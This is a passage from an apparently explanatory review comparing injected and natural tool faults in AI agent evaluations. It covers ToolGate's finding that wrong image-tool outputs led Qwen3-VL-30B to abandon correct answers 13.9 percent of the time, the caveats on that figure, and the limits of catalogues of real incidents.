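None of this shows that injected faults resemble the errors real tools make. *ToolGate* offers a rare comparison, because its agents used image-analysis tools that made mistakes without any being injected. The researchers asked the agent, Qwen3-VL-30B, for its best answer immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 of the calls they examined, the tool's output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these, or 13.9 percent.

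Natural mistakes look far less harmful than the same paper's artificial fault, a false report that a visible object was absent, which removed most of the agent's belief in what it saw. But the artificial report always contradicted the fact in question, while a natural mistake may concern a part of the image irrelevant to the answer. The two tests also used different measures.

The 13.9 percent is uncertain. A language model decided which tool outputs were wrong, and two rounds of its labelling disagreed on 35 percent of the calls about whether the output could be checked or was correct. There is also no matching figure for correct outputs. Across all 15,782 calls in the study, 9.9 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one. The figure must be higher as a share of the calls that started with a right answer. If 70 percent of all calls started with one, it would be 14 percent, so wrong outputs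 may have been no more harmful than the average tool call.

Natural faults can also arise outside the tool. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection, traces them to the whole chain connecting the agent to a tool, including the wrapper code and the programming interface. Some of these failures return partial results that later steps can still use, and changing one number in an otherwise complete output will not reproduce them.

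Experiments can take more realistic faults from catalogues of real incidents, as Panthi and Abdelfattah's incident-based test does. But a catalogue includes only failures that somebody noticed. In the production system their catalogue came from, people reading the output were the first to catch 70 percent of the recorded silent failures, so the most believable errors may never have been recorded. Checking a sample of ordinary tool calls, as *ToolGate* did, avoids this bias if the checker is reliable.
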